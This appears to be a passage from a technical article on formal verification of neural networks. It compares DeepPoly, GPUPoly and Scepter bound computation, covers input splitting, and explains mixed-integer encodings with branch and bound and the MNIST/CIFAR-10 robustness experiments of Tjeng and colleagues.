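Both versions are now part of larger verifiers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists Marabou, which used DeepPoly to tighten its bounds before an exact search, and α,β-CROWN, which combined an extended CROWN with branch and bound. ERAN took its bounds from GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

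## What DeepPoly proves and how large a network it can handle

DeepPoly's bounds are always valid, but only experiments can show how often they are tight enough to prove a property of a trained network. The results depend heavily on the perturbation radius, the depth of the network and the training method. Time and memory also limit how large a network DeepPoly can handle. The largest network in the 2019 evaluation had 88,500 neurons, and a 2026 implementation computes the same bounds for one with 13.6 million.

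### The 2019 evaluation

Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and discarded those that the network misclassified, so their percentages are shares of the correctly classified images. The images that DeepPoly fails to verify are undecided and may have no counterexamples.

The first experiment compared DeepPoly with three other analysers on an MNIST network with 610 neurons in six layers. These were DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2, an earlier abstract interpreter built on general-purpose domains. All four ran on a single thread, since AI2 does not parallelize well. Over six radii from 0.005 to 0.03, DeepPoly proved the most properties and took the least time. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin, while AI2 was the slowest and least precise.

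The remaining experiments compared parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ. On fully connected networks DeepPoly was clearly ahead:

| Network | Neurons | Hidden layers | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium | 1,810 | 9 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, big | 4,106 | 4 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 6 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 6 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
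| CIFAR-10, small | 610 | 6 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1,810 | 9 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, big | 7,178 | 7 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on every network in this table, by up to seven times on the small CIFAR-10 network. The sigmoid and tanh rows overstate the typical difference between the two methods because they show radii at which DeepZ could already prove very little. On both datasets, DeepPoly proved more on the big network than on the medium one, which has fewer neurons but more layers. That suggests depth matters more than the number of neurons, although the networks may also differ in their actual robustness.

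### Why DeepZ was faster on convolutional networks

The largest networks in the evaluation were convolutional, and the results are much closer on these. Singh and colleagues trained all the networks below with DiffAI, a method designed to make them easy to verify. Times are average seconds per image.

| Network | Neurons | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
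|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepPoly took between 3 and 10 times as long as DeepZ and gained almost nothing over it at the smaller radii. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks, but DeepZ is one percentage point ahead on ConvBig at $\epsilon = 0.2$. DeepZ also proved slightly more on a small DiffAI-trained MNIST network up to $\epsilon = 0.10$, but at 0.12 it fell to 53%, against DeepPoly's 70%. Such results are possible because neither method's ReLU region contains the other's.

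Singh and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to sparsity. A neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, whereas a convolutional neuron takes input from only a small window, so most of its coefficients are zero. DeepZ computes the neuron's equation once, by adding up the few equations in that window. DeepPoly starts with an equally short expression but has to rewrite it in terms of each earlier layer in turn, and it gains terms as the window widens. DeepPoly's 2019 implementation made less use of the zeros than DeepZ's did.

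### How precision falls with radius and depth

The 2021 verification competition shows more clearly what plain DeepPoly leaves undecided, because it includes attacks as well as proofs. Bak and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 residual networks, which have some connections that skip layers. ResNet-2B has five convolutional layers and ResNet-4B has nine, and both have two fully connected layers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and ran plain CROWN, which they treat as equivalent to DeepPoly, on each network. They also attacked every image using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step towards misclassification and then moves the image back into the allowed box. Each attack ran for 100 steps and restarted five times.

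| Network | ReLUs | $\epsilon$ | Classified correctly | Survived the attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 1/255 | 69.25% | 62.24% | 57.16% |
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 2/255 | 69.25% | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 1/255 | 77.20% | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 2/255 | 77.20% | 61.41% | 0.24% |

Misclassified images count as failures in these percentages, unlike in the 2019 ones. The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns, because a proof guarantees robustness but an attack may miss a counterexample. For ResNet-2B at 1/255, that range is only five percentage points wide. For ResNet-4B at 2/255, it runs from 0.24% to 61.41%, so the proof gives almost no information about how robust the network is.

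Doubling the radius reduced the proved share of the surviving images from 92% to 49% on the smaller network, and from 33% to 0.4% on the larger one. The larger network withstood the attack better at both radii, so the drop is unlikely to reflect weaker robustness. It comes mostly from looser bounds. (The two networks differ in number of neurons as well as depth, so the comparison does not isolate either.)

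In the first layer, if no pixel reaches its limit of 0 or 1, a neuron with weights $w_i$ and pre-activation value $c$ at the original image is unstable exactly when $|c| < \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A larger radius $\epsilon$ therefore makes more neurons unstable and widens the range of those already unstable, which enlarges the region between DeepPoly's two lines.

Loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in later layers looser. Take a neuron whose true pre-activation range is $[0.2, 1]$. It is always active, so DeepPoly would lose no precision there if it computed this range exactly. But if earlier approximations have widened the computed range to $[-0.2, 1.4]$, DeepPoly treats the neuron as unstable and uses the upper line $1.4(x + 0.2)/1.6$. At $x = 0.2$ this line allows an output of 0.35 where the network produces 0.2. The next layer multiplies the extra 0.15 by its weights and adds it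 to similar errors from other neurons. That widens more ranges, and some of them now cross 0. Singh and colleagues measured the percentage of unstable neurons on two of their MNIST networks, and it was lower with DeepPoly than with DeepZ at every radius they tried.

### How training changes the result

Both residual networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify attacked images correctly. This makes counterexamples harder to find but does not directly tighten the verifier's bounds. DiffAI computes bounds on the whole box during training, using zonotopes like DeepZ's, and adjusts the weights until those bounds support the right class. This favors weights that keep the approximation errors small.

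For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of the same small convolutional network, one normally, one with PGD attacks and one with DiffAI. The DiffAI version was the most provably robust on both datasets, and on MNIST DeepPoly also ran up to twice as fast on it as on the other two. A high proved percentage on a DiffAI-trained network therefore reflects the training as well as the verifier, and it does not predict how much DeepPoly would prove on a normally trained network of the same size.

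### What GPUPoly changed

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* introduced GPUPoly, which keeps DeepPoly's relaxation but reorganises the computation for graphics processors. GPUPoly stacks the current expressions for all the neurons in a layer as the rows of one matrix. Multiplying this matrix by an affine layer's weight matrix takes all the expressions back through that layer at once.

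For convolutional layers, most entries of these matrices are zero. Implementations that used standard matrix routines ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly instead computes each neuron's dependence set, the neurons that can appear in its expression after a given number of steps back. In one example, a neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back (a $3 \times 3 \times 2$ block) and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back (a $4 \times 4 \times 2$ block). GPUPoly packs only those neurons' coefficients into a small dense matrix, which a graphics processor multiplies efficiently.

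GPUPoly also limits back-substitution to ReLUs that interval arithmetic cannot show to be always active or always inactive. For the other ReLUs, DeepPoly's linear bounds are already exact, and a tighter numerical range would not change them. The poster for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* reports the same precision as DeepPoly and a large speedup on most networks, but no change in running time on PGD-trained ones.

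*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports GPUPoly's running times with and without this shortcut. Both networks below are ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10 with 558,080 neurons each.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Every neuron back-substituted | Stable neurons skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAI | 0.001 | 97.2 s per image | 0.22 s per image |
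| PGD | 0.00004 | 99.3 s per image | 36.3 s per image |

The shortcut makes the analysis about 450 times faster on the DiffAI network but less than three times faster on the PGD network, even though the PGD network is analyzed at a radius 25 times smaller. This suggests that interval arithmetic is enough for nearly every neuron after DiffAI training but for far fewer after PGD training.

The same effect matters for GPUPoly's best-known result. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* states that GPUPoly can prove the robustness of a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. When Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a DiffAI-trained ResNet34 with 967,680 neurons, it took 0.41 seconds per image with the back-substitution shortcut and 492 seconds without it. The two tests may have used different networks or settings, but they indicate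 that verifying a million-neuron network takes milliseconds only if most neurons can skip back-substitution.

### How Scepter separates structure from numbers

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues developed Scepter, which generates a separate verification program for each network architecture. They distinguish structural from numerical work in back-substitution. Structural work determines which coefficients can be nonzero, where to store them and which blocks to multiply. Numerical work computes the coefficients.

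The example has seven inputs in a row, a convolution that reads three neighbours at a time, a ReLU layer and a second convolution of the same width. The lower bound on an output starts as a combination of three ReLU outputs. Replacing each ReLU by its lower line multiplies its coefficient by the line's slope, and replacing the first convolution leaves an expression in five neighbouring inputs. The weights and the image affect the coefficients, but the growth from three terms to five depends only on the architecture.

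The ReLU step also increases the memory the analysis needs. All positions in a convolution share the same weights, so the second convolution in the example has only three distinct coefficients for its three outputs. Each ReLU has its own slope, so multiplying the coefficients by the slopes produces nine separate numbers. For a layer with $32 \times 32$ positions, storing separate coefficients for each position takes 1,024 times as much memory.

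A general-purpose implementation repeats the structural decisions for every image. The CPU makes them while the GPU waits, and sometimes has to read back a computed coefficient before choosing the next step. Scepter makes these decisions once, before it receives any image. For DeepPoly, it follows the network's connections instead of testing which coefficients are nonzero, so it performs some substitutions that have zero coefficients and don't affect the result. The resulting program works for other weights, images and radii on the same architecture. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that it returns the same bounds as the general program in exact arithmetic, so Scepter speeds up DeepPoly without making it more precise.

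In their tests on 44 networks, Scepter ran DeepPoly on a graphics processor 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly and 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the CROWN library inside α,β-CROWN. The speed-ups in this paragraph are geometric means over networks that both programs completed. Scepter was 8.48 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, but 1.95 times as fast on those with between 100,000 and a million. Between the same two size groups, its speed-up over GPUPoly grew from 6.02 to 9.32 times. On a subset of ten networks, the separation made DeepPoly 10.6 times faster than the general program that Scepter builds on, and an optimising compiler added a further factor of 1.8.

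On CPUs, Scepter's implementation of DeepPoly was 87.4 times as fast as ERAN's, excluding the two largest networks. This gap reflects ERAN's older code more than DeepPoly itself, since Scepter was only 2.04 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on the same hardware.

### Finishing an analysis and proving robustness

Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison completed was the ResNet34, with 967,680 neurons. α,β-CROWN, which does more than compute DeepPoly bounds, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

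Completing a network means computing bounds for it. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" networks, but their results don't include the number or percentage of images proved robust on either one, so it is unclear how often DeepPoly's bounds are tight enough to be useful at this size.

The test conditions were also lenient, with a radius of 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are $1/255$, or about 0.0039, apart. That is 98 times the first radius and 52 times the second, so neither box would contain any other 8-bit image. Even so, analysing one image took 190 seconds on ResNet50 and 909 seconds on VGG-16, against a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Plain DeepPoly proved 0.24% of images on ResNet-4B at 2/255, so there is little reason to expect many proofs on much deeper networks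 at ordinary radii unless training made them easy to verify.

### Splitting the input region

Faster bounds can lead to more proofs if the verifier divides the input box into smaller boxes and analyses each separately. On a smaller box, the pre-activation ranges are narrower and fewer neurons are unstable. The small network from the earlier sections shows the effect. DeepPoly's upper bound on $x_7$ was 3, too high to prove that $x_7$ never exceeds 2.5, but three boxes are enough:

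- For $x_1$ in $[-1, 0]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, the bound is $x_7 \le (2x_1 + 4)/3 \le 4/3$.
- For $x_1$ and $x_2$ both in $[0, 1]$, the ReLU on $x_3$ is always active, and $x_7 \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5 \le 2.5$.
- For $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 0]$, the ReLU on $x_4$ is always active instead, and the bound is again 2.5.

Singh and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to prove robustness to rotation. They took one image of a handwritten 3, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001 and then allowed any rotation between $-45$ and 65 degrees. The proof failed with one box around all the rotated images, because the box contained too many images that no rotation produces. They then divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree and computed a box for each from 300 smaller pieces. Computing the boxes took about two and a half minutes, and DeepPoly then proved robustness for all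 220 in five and a half minutes.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how much Scepter's speed helps with splitting. They gave Scepter and auto_LiRPA the same splitting procedure and the same DeepPoly analysis, so only the speed of the bound computation differed. In the first test, each tool had 25 seconds to prove each of 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor. Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds, at a median of 6.27 million boxes per second. auto_LiRPA proved 12 and timed out on the other 68.

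The second test had 36 problems about safety certificates for control systems and a limit of 100 seconds. Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32, and each found 18 counterexamples. Scepter was 3.37 times faster on the problems that both solved, but speed mattered much less in this test and led to only one additional proof.

This method suits controllers because they usually have few inputs. Halving the range of each of $d$ inputs creates $2^d$ boxes, or 64 for six inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each range just once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes.

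## How a mixed-integer program encodes a network exactly

Splitting the input box works for a controller with six inputs but not for an image with 3,072. A mixed-integer program splits on neurons instead. Each unstable ReLU has only two cases, active and inactive, so it is assigned a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a general-purpose solver searches over the values of these variables. Affine layers are already linear constraints, so only the activation functions need an encoding.

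### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let $y = \max(0, x)$, with valid bounds $l < 0 < u$ on $x$, and let $a$ be a binary variable. The encoding that Tjeng and colleagues use is

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The first two inequalities keep $y$ on or above the ReLU's graph. The other two are caps, and $a$ selects the one that matters.

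- If $a = 0$, the third inequality gives $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$. Then $y \ge x$ forces $x \le 0$, and the fourth inequality only repeats that $x \ge l$.
- If $a = 1$, the fourth inequality gives $y \le x$, so $y = x$. Then $y \ge 0$ forces $x \ge 0$, and the third inequality only repeats that $x \le u$.

Conversely, every $x$ between $l$ and $u$ fits one of the two cases ($x = 0$ fits both). The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the graph. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to a whole network, provided that all the bounds are valid on the region. If some $u$ were too small, the constraints would exclude values that the network takes, and the solver could miss a counterexample.

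Optimisation researchers call this a big-M formulation because $l$ and $u$ serve as constants large enough to switch a constraint off. It is compact, with one binary variable and a fixed number of inequalities per neuron. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used encoding.

If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. To see what it then allows, multiply the third inequality by $-l$ and the fourth by $u$, both of which are positive, and add them:

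$$(u-l)\,y \;\le\; -l\,u\,a + u\,x - u\,l\,(1-a) \;=\; u\,(x-l).$$

The variable $a$ cancels, leaving the line through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, which is DeepPoly's upper line. Every point between that line and the ReLU's graph is allowed, because setting $a = (x-l)/(u-l)$ makes both upper bounds on $y$ equal to the line's value at $x$. For example, with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, setting $a = 0.25$ lets $y$ reach 0.75 at $x = 0$.

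Allowing the encoding's binary variable to take fractional values gives the triangle relaxation. It contains both lower lines, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, of which DeepPoly can keep only one. A linear-programming solver can keep both because it treats them as separate constraints and never substitutes one expression into another. The triangle is the tightest convex region for a ReLU as a function of $x$ alone, but Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) derive stronger formulations that also use the individual inputs from which $x$ is computed, in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*.

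### Max-pooling and other layers

For a max-pooling neuron $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ with bounds $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, the encoding has one binary variable per input:

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + (1-a_i)(u_{-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $u_{-i}$ is the largest upper limit among the other inputs. Exactly one $a_i$ equals 1, and for that input the constraints give $y = x_i$. For each of the others, the cap is at least $u_{-i}$, which $y$ cannot exceed, so it has no effect. An input whose upper limit is no greater than some other input's lower limit can never be needed as the maximum, and the verifier drops it before writing the constraints.

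When $y$ is the maximum of two inputs $x_1 \in [0, 3]$ and $x_2 \in [1, 2]$, DeepPoly's upper bound on $y$ is the constant 3. The mixed-integer encoding instead uses the upper bounds $y \le x_1 + 2(1-a_1)$ and $y \le x_2 + 2(1-a_2)$, and it represents the maximum exactly.

Convolutions, average pooling, skip connections and, after training, batch normalisation are all affine, so linear constraints can encode them exactly. Sigmoid and tanh are not piecewise linear, so no finite set of linear constraints and integer variables can reproduce them exactly. The method is therefore restricted to piecewise-linear networks, while DeepPoly can also handle sigmoid and tanh.

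### Constraints that describe a counterexample

To test local robustness, the verifier writes down everything that a counterexample $x'$ would have to satisfy. Each pixel $x'_i$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$ and between 0 and 1, the variables for later neurons obey the constraints of their layers, and some rival class scores at least as high as the original class $k$:

$$f_k(x') \;\le\; \max_{j \ne k} f_j(x').$$

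The maximum over the rivals needs the same encoding as max-pooling. Alternatively, the verifier can run one program per rival, each with the single linear constraint $f_k(x') \le f_j(x')$. (Solvers accept only inequalities that allow equality, so a tie counts as a violation.)

If the solver finds a point that satisfies all the constraints, the pixel variables give a counterexample in the box, and the remaining variables give the values that the network computes on it. Conversely, any counterexample in the box, together with the values the network computes on it, satisfies all the constraints. So if the program is infeasible, the box contains no counterexample and the property holds.

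The linear relaxation, which allows fractional $a$, also proves the property if it is infeasible, but a feasible point with fractional $a$ may not be a counterexample.

The first question about the small network is whether $x_{11}$ always exceeds $x_{12}$. A counterexample would need $x_{11} \le x_{12}$. Since $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ and $x_{12} = x_{10}$, this means $x_9 \le -1$, which contradicts $x_9 \ge 0$. The relaxation is already infeasible, so the solver never has to fix a binary variable.

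### Minimising a margin or a distance

The same encoding works for optimisation. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) add a final neuron that computes how far the property is from failing, such as $f_k - f_j$, and minimise its output. A positive minimum proves the property and gives the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

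The solver seldom has to find the exact minimum. It can stop with a proof once its lower bound is above 0, and the mixed-integer verifier that Bunel and colleagues tested stops at the first negative value it finds. An advantage of optimising is that an unfinished run still gives a bound on the margin. Bunel and colleagues also found that properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy to decide, while those with a narrow margin were much harder for every method. This may explain why two properties of the same network can differ greatly in difficulty.

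A verifier can instead find the distance to the nearest counterexample. It treats $\epsilon$ as a variable, requires $\epsilon \ge x'_i - x_i$ and $\epsilon \ge x_i - x'_i$ for every pixel, and minimises $\epsilon$ subject to the network misclassifying $x'$. This minimum determines whether the network is robust at any given radius. However, the size of the box is not known in advance, so the bounds $l$ and $u$ must hold on a larger region.

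Tjeng and colleagues used exact distances to measure how far the radii proven by incomplete verifiers of the time fell short. On two ordinarily trained MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, the largest radius an incomplete verifier could prove was, on average, less than half the true distance. They also report finding these distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, but they took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper, which may have used different hardware.

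### Branch and bound on the small network

Solvers decide mixed-integer programs by branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the linear program. If the resulting bound is enough to decide the question, it stops. Otherwise, it picks a binary variable, creates one subproblem with the variable fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, and repeats the process on each. The original problem and each subproblem are nodes of the search tree. Bunel and colleagues point out that fixing the variable at 0 or 1 is the same as declaring the ReLU inactive or active, and that Reluplex fits the same scheme.

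The second question about the small network, whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5, was the one that DeepPoly could not answer. It involves two unstable ReLUs, both with $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the program is to maximise $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_5 &\ge 0, & x_5 &\ge x_1 + x_2, & x_5 &\le 2a_5, & x_5 &\le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1-a_5),\\
x_6 &\ge 0, & x_6 &\ge x_1 - x_2, & x_6 &\le 2a_6, & x_6 &\le x_1 - x_2 + 2(1-a_6),
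\end{aligned}
$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The search visits five nodes:

| Node | Fixed | Largest $x_7$ allowed | Reached at $(x_1, x_2)$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 3 | $(1, 0)$ | split on $a_5$ |
| 2 | $a_5 = 0$ | 2 | $(1, -1)$ | close |
| 3 | $a_5 = 1$ | 3 | $(1, 1)$ | split on $a_6$ |
| 4 | $a_5 = 1$, $a_6 = 0$ | 2 | $(1, 1)$ | close |
| 5 | $a_5 = 1$, $a_6 = 1$ | 2 | $(1, 0)$ | close |

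At the root, the two triangles give $x_7 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, the same bound Singh and colleagues obtain with DeepPoly. The solution at $(1, 0)$ has $a_5 = a_6 = 0.75$ and $x_5 = x_6 = 1.5$, but the network computes 1 for both neurons.

Fixing $a_5 = 0$ removes $x_5$ from the sum and leaves $x_7 = x_6 \le \tfrac12 x_4 + 1 \le 2$. That is below 2.5, so the solver closes the node without ever fixing $a_6$. Fixing $a_5 = 1$ makes $x_5$ equal to $x_3$, but the triangle for $x_6$ is still loose:

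$$x_7 \;\le\; x_3 + \tfrac12 x_4 + 1 \;=\; \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3.$$

The bound of 3 comes from the corner $(1, 1)$, where $x_4 = 0$ but the relaxation allows $x_6 = 1$. After the split on $a_6$, no relaxation remains. The sum is $x_3$ when $a_6 = 0$ and $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$ when $a_6 = 1$, and neither exceeds 2. Every closed node has a bound of 2, so the property holds and the true maximum is 2.

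In the yes-or-no form, the program has no objective and contains the extra constraint $x_7 \ge 2.5$. Nodes 1 and 3 are then feasible as linear programs, and nodes 2, 4 and 5 are infeasible. The solver reports the whole program infeasible once every branch has ended in an infeasible node.

Checking the four sign cases one by one takes four linear programs, so the search saves no work on a network this small. It can save work on larger networks by closing nodes early, because closing a node with $m$ binary variables still free settles all $2^m$ combinations of their values. Closing node 2, for example, settled both values of $a_6$.

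The root's solution is enough to refute the property that $x_7$ is always at most 1.5, without any branching. The root's bound of 3 does not prove the property, but the solution contains the input $(1, 0)$, and running the network on that input gives $x_7 = 2$. The input is a valid counterexample even though the relaxation gave the wrong value of $x_7$ for it.

### Why loose bounds slow the solver

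The encoding is exact for any valid $l$ and $u$, so loose bounds cannot change the answer. But they enlarge the triangles, which weakens the linear programs, so the solver closes fewer nodes. If the only known bounds on $x_3$ and $x_4$ were $[-10, 10]$, the root's bound on $x_7$ would be 11 instead of 3. Fixing $a_5 = 0$ would give a bound of 6, which is too high to close the node. The solver would then have to visit all four leaves, and the tree would grow from five nodes to seven. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, the same effect repeats at every level of the tree.

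Tight bounds also remove binary variables. The verifier writes a stable neuron as the linear constraint $y = 0$ or $y = x$, so the solver does not need to branch on it.

Interval arithmetic tends to give loose bounds in deep networks. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, found that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. They tightened them by solving two linear programs per neuron. On 1,080 networks, this roughly halved the distance between $l$ and $u$ and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points on average. On problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, the tighter bounds reduced its time to a geometric mean of 57% of the original, but it did not finish many more problems within 300 seconds. These networks approximated mathematical functions of two inputs, so the figures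 may not carry over to image classifiers.

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of neuron bounds on MNIST classifiers, with a perturbation radius of 0.18: a crude bound shared by a whole layer, bounds from linear programs, and bounds from solving a mixed-integer program for each neuron. The solver finished the most verification problems with the mixed-integer bounds. However, the linear-programming bounds were nearly as tight, took far less time to compute, and let the solver get more problems overall to within 1% of the optimum. On shallow networks, the crude bounds did about as well as the others.

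### How Tjeng and colleagues prepare the program

Tjeng and colleagues divide the running time into build time, when the verifier finds bounds, and solve time, when the solver works on the main program. Tighter bounds increase build time but reduce solve time. Their progressive bound tightening avoids part of this trade-off by skipping tighter bounds that would not help.

For each ReLU, the verifier first computes an upper limit on its input by interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, the neuron is always inactive and the verifier moves on. Otherwise, it computes the lower limit and moves on if that is at least 0. If neither limit settles the sign, it solves linear programs for the same two limits, again stopping as soon as one settles the sign. In the first layer it uses only interval arithmetic, which is exact there because the pixels vary independently.

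On the small network, interval arithmetic gives $x_7$ the range $[0, 4]$, so its ReLU is active and a tighter range would not change the encoding. For $x_8$ it gives $[-2, 2]$, and the verifier solves two linear programs, which return the same range. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding methods between these two steps that take more computation than interval arithmetic but less than linear programming, and DeepPoly's bounds would fit there.

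The verifier strengthens the program further by computing all bounds over the box around the given image, rather than over every possible image, and by keeping $l$ and $u$ separate. Several earlier encodings replaced both with one number, $M = \max(-l, u)$. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, using $M = 3$ doubles the height of the relaxation at $x = 0$ from 0.75 to 1.5. At the output, the verifier discards any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

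None of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of these choices by removing them one at a time. The test used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the times are averages per image:

| Removed | Build time | Solve time | Nodes explored (mean) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
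| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restriction to the box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Separate $l$ and $u$ | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Progressive tightening skips useless work, so it halves the build time without changing how hard the program is to solve. The other two choices make the program harder. Using bounds over all possible images makes the search more than 300 times larger. The build time in the table is low for these bounds because the verifier can reuse them, and it excludes the initial computation of about an hour. Replacing $l$ and $u$ with $M$ also increases the build time, presumably because the bounds for later layers come from linear programs that contain the weakened constraints.

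### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments measured adversarial error, the share of test images for which the box contains a misclassified image. This includes images that the network gets wrong without any change. An image counts toward the error if the solver finds a counterexample, but not if it proves that none exists, so deciding every image gives the exact error.

The experiments used five architectures. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, and MLP-B has two of 200 each. CNN-A has two convolutional layers, CNN-B has four, and RES is a residual network with nine. Some networks were trained adversarially with PGD attacks. The others were trained with one of two certified training methods, which, like DiffAI, minimise a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. One method derives this bound from a linear program and the other, marked SDP below, from a semidefinite program.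 The commercial solver Gurobi ran on eight virtual processors, with a limit of 1,200 seconds of solve time per image.

| Network | Training | $\epsilon$ | Wrong without any change | Counterexample found | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A | certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST CNN-A | certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 0 | 7.3 s |
| MNIST CNN-A | certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 0 | 5.1 s |
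| MNIST CNN-A | certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 0 | 5.1 s |
| MNIST CNN-B | certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46.3 s |
| MNIST CNN-B | certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 24.12% | 0.07% | 98.8 s |
| MNIST MLP-B | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 0 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST CNN-A | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 135.7 s |
| MNIST MLP-A | certified (SDP) | 0.1 | 4.18% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22.4 s |
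| CIFAR-10 RES | certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15.2 s |

In five rows of the table, the solver decided every image. Tjeng and colleagues describe 4.38% as the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A PGD attack had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and an incomplete verifier that it was at most 5.82%. Deciding the whole test set took about ten hours, roughly as long as training the network.

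Exact answers also show how much an attack can miss. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, PGD found counterexamples for 39.22% of the images, nearly ten percentage points below the share that had one. It mostly missed images whose nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the box, so a network could look robust under PGD simply because its counterexamples are near that edge.

The worst result is for MLP-A, one of the smallest networks, where the solver ran out of time on 16.45% of the images. For 372 of those images, an incomplete verifier designed together with the network's training method had already found a proof. Results under a time limit also depend on the solver. On the first network in the table, Gurobi decided every image, while the free solvers Cbc and GLPK left about 0.5% and almost 4% undecided, respectively.

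### Why a network with 107,496 ReLUs was manageable

In the worst case, the search tree doubles with every binary variable, so one might expect the number of unstable neurons to predict the running time. The measurements of Tjeng and colleagues support this only loosely:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Classes discarded (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP-B | PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
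| MNIST CNN-A, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
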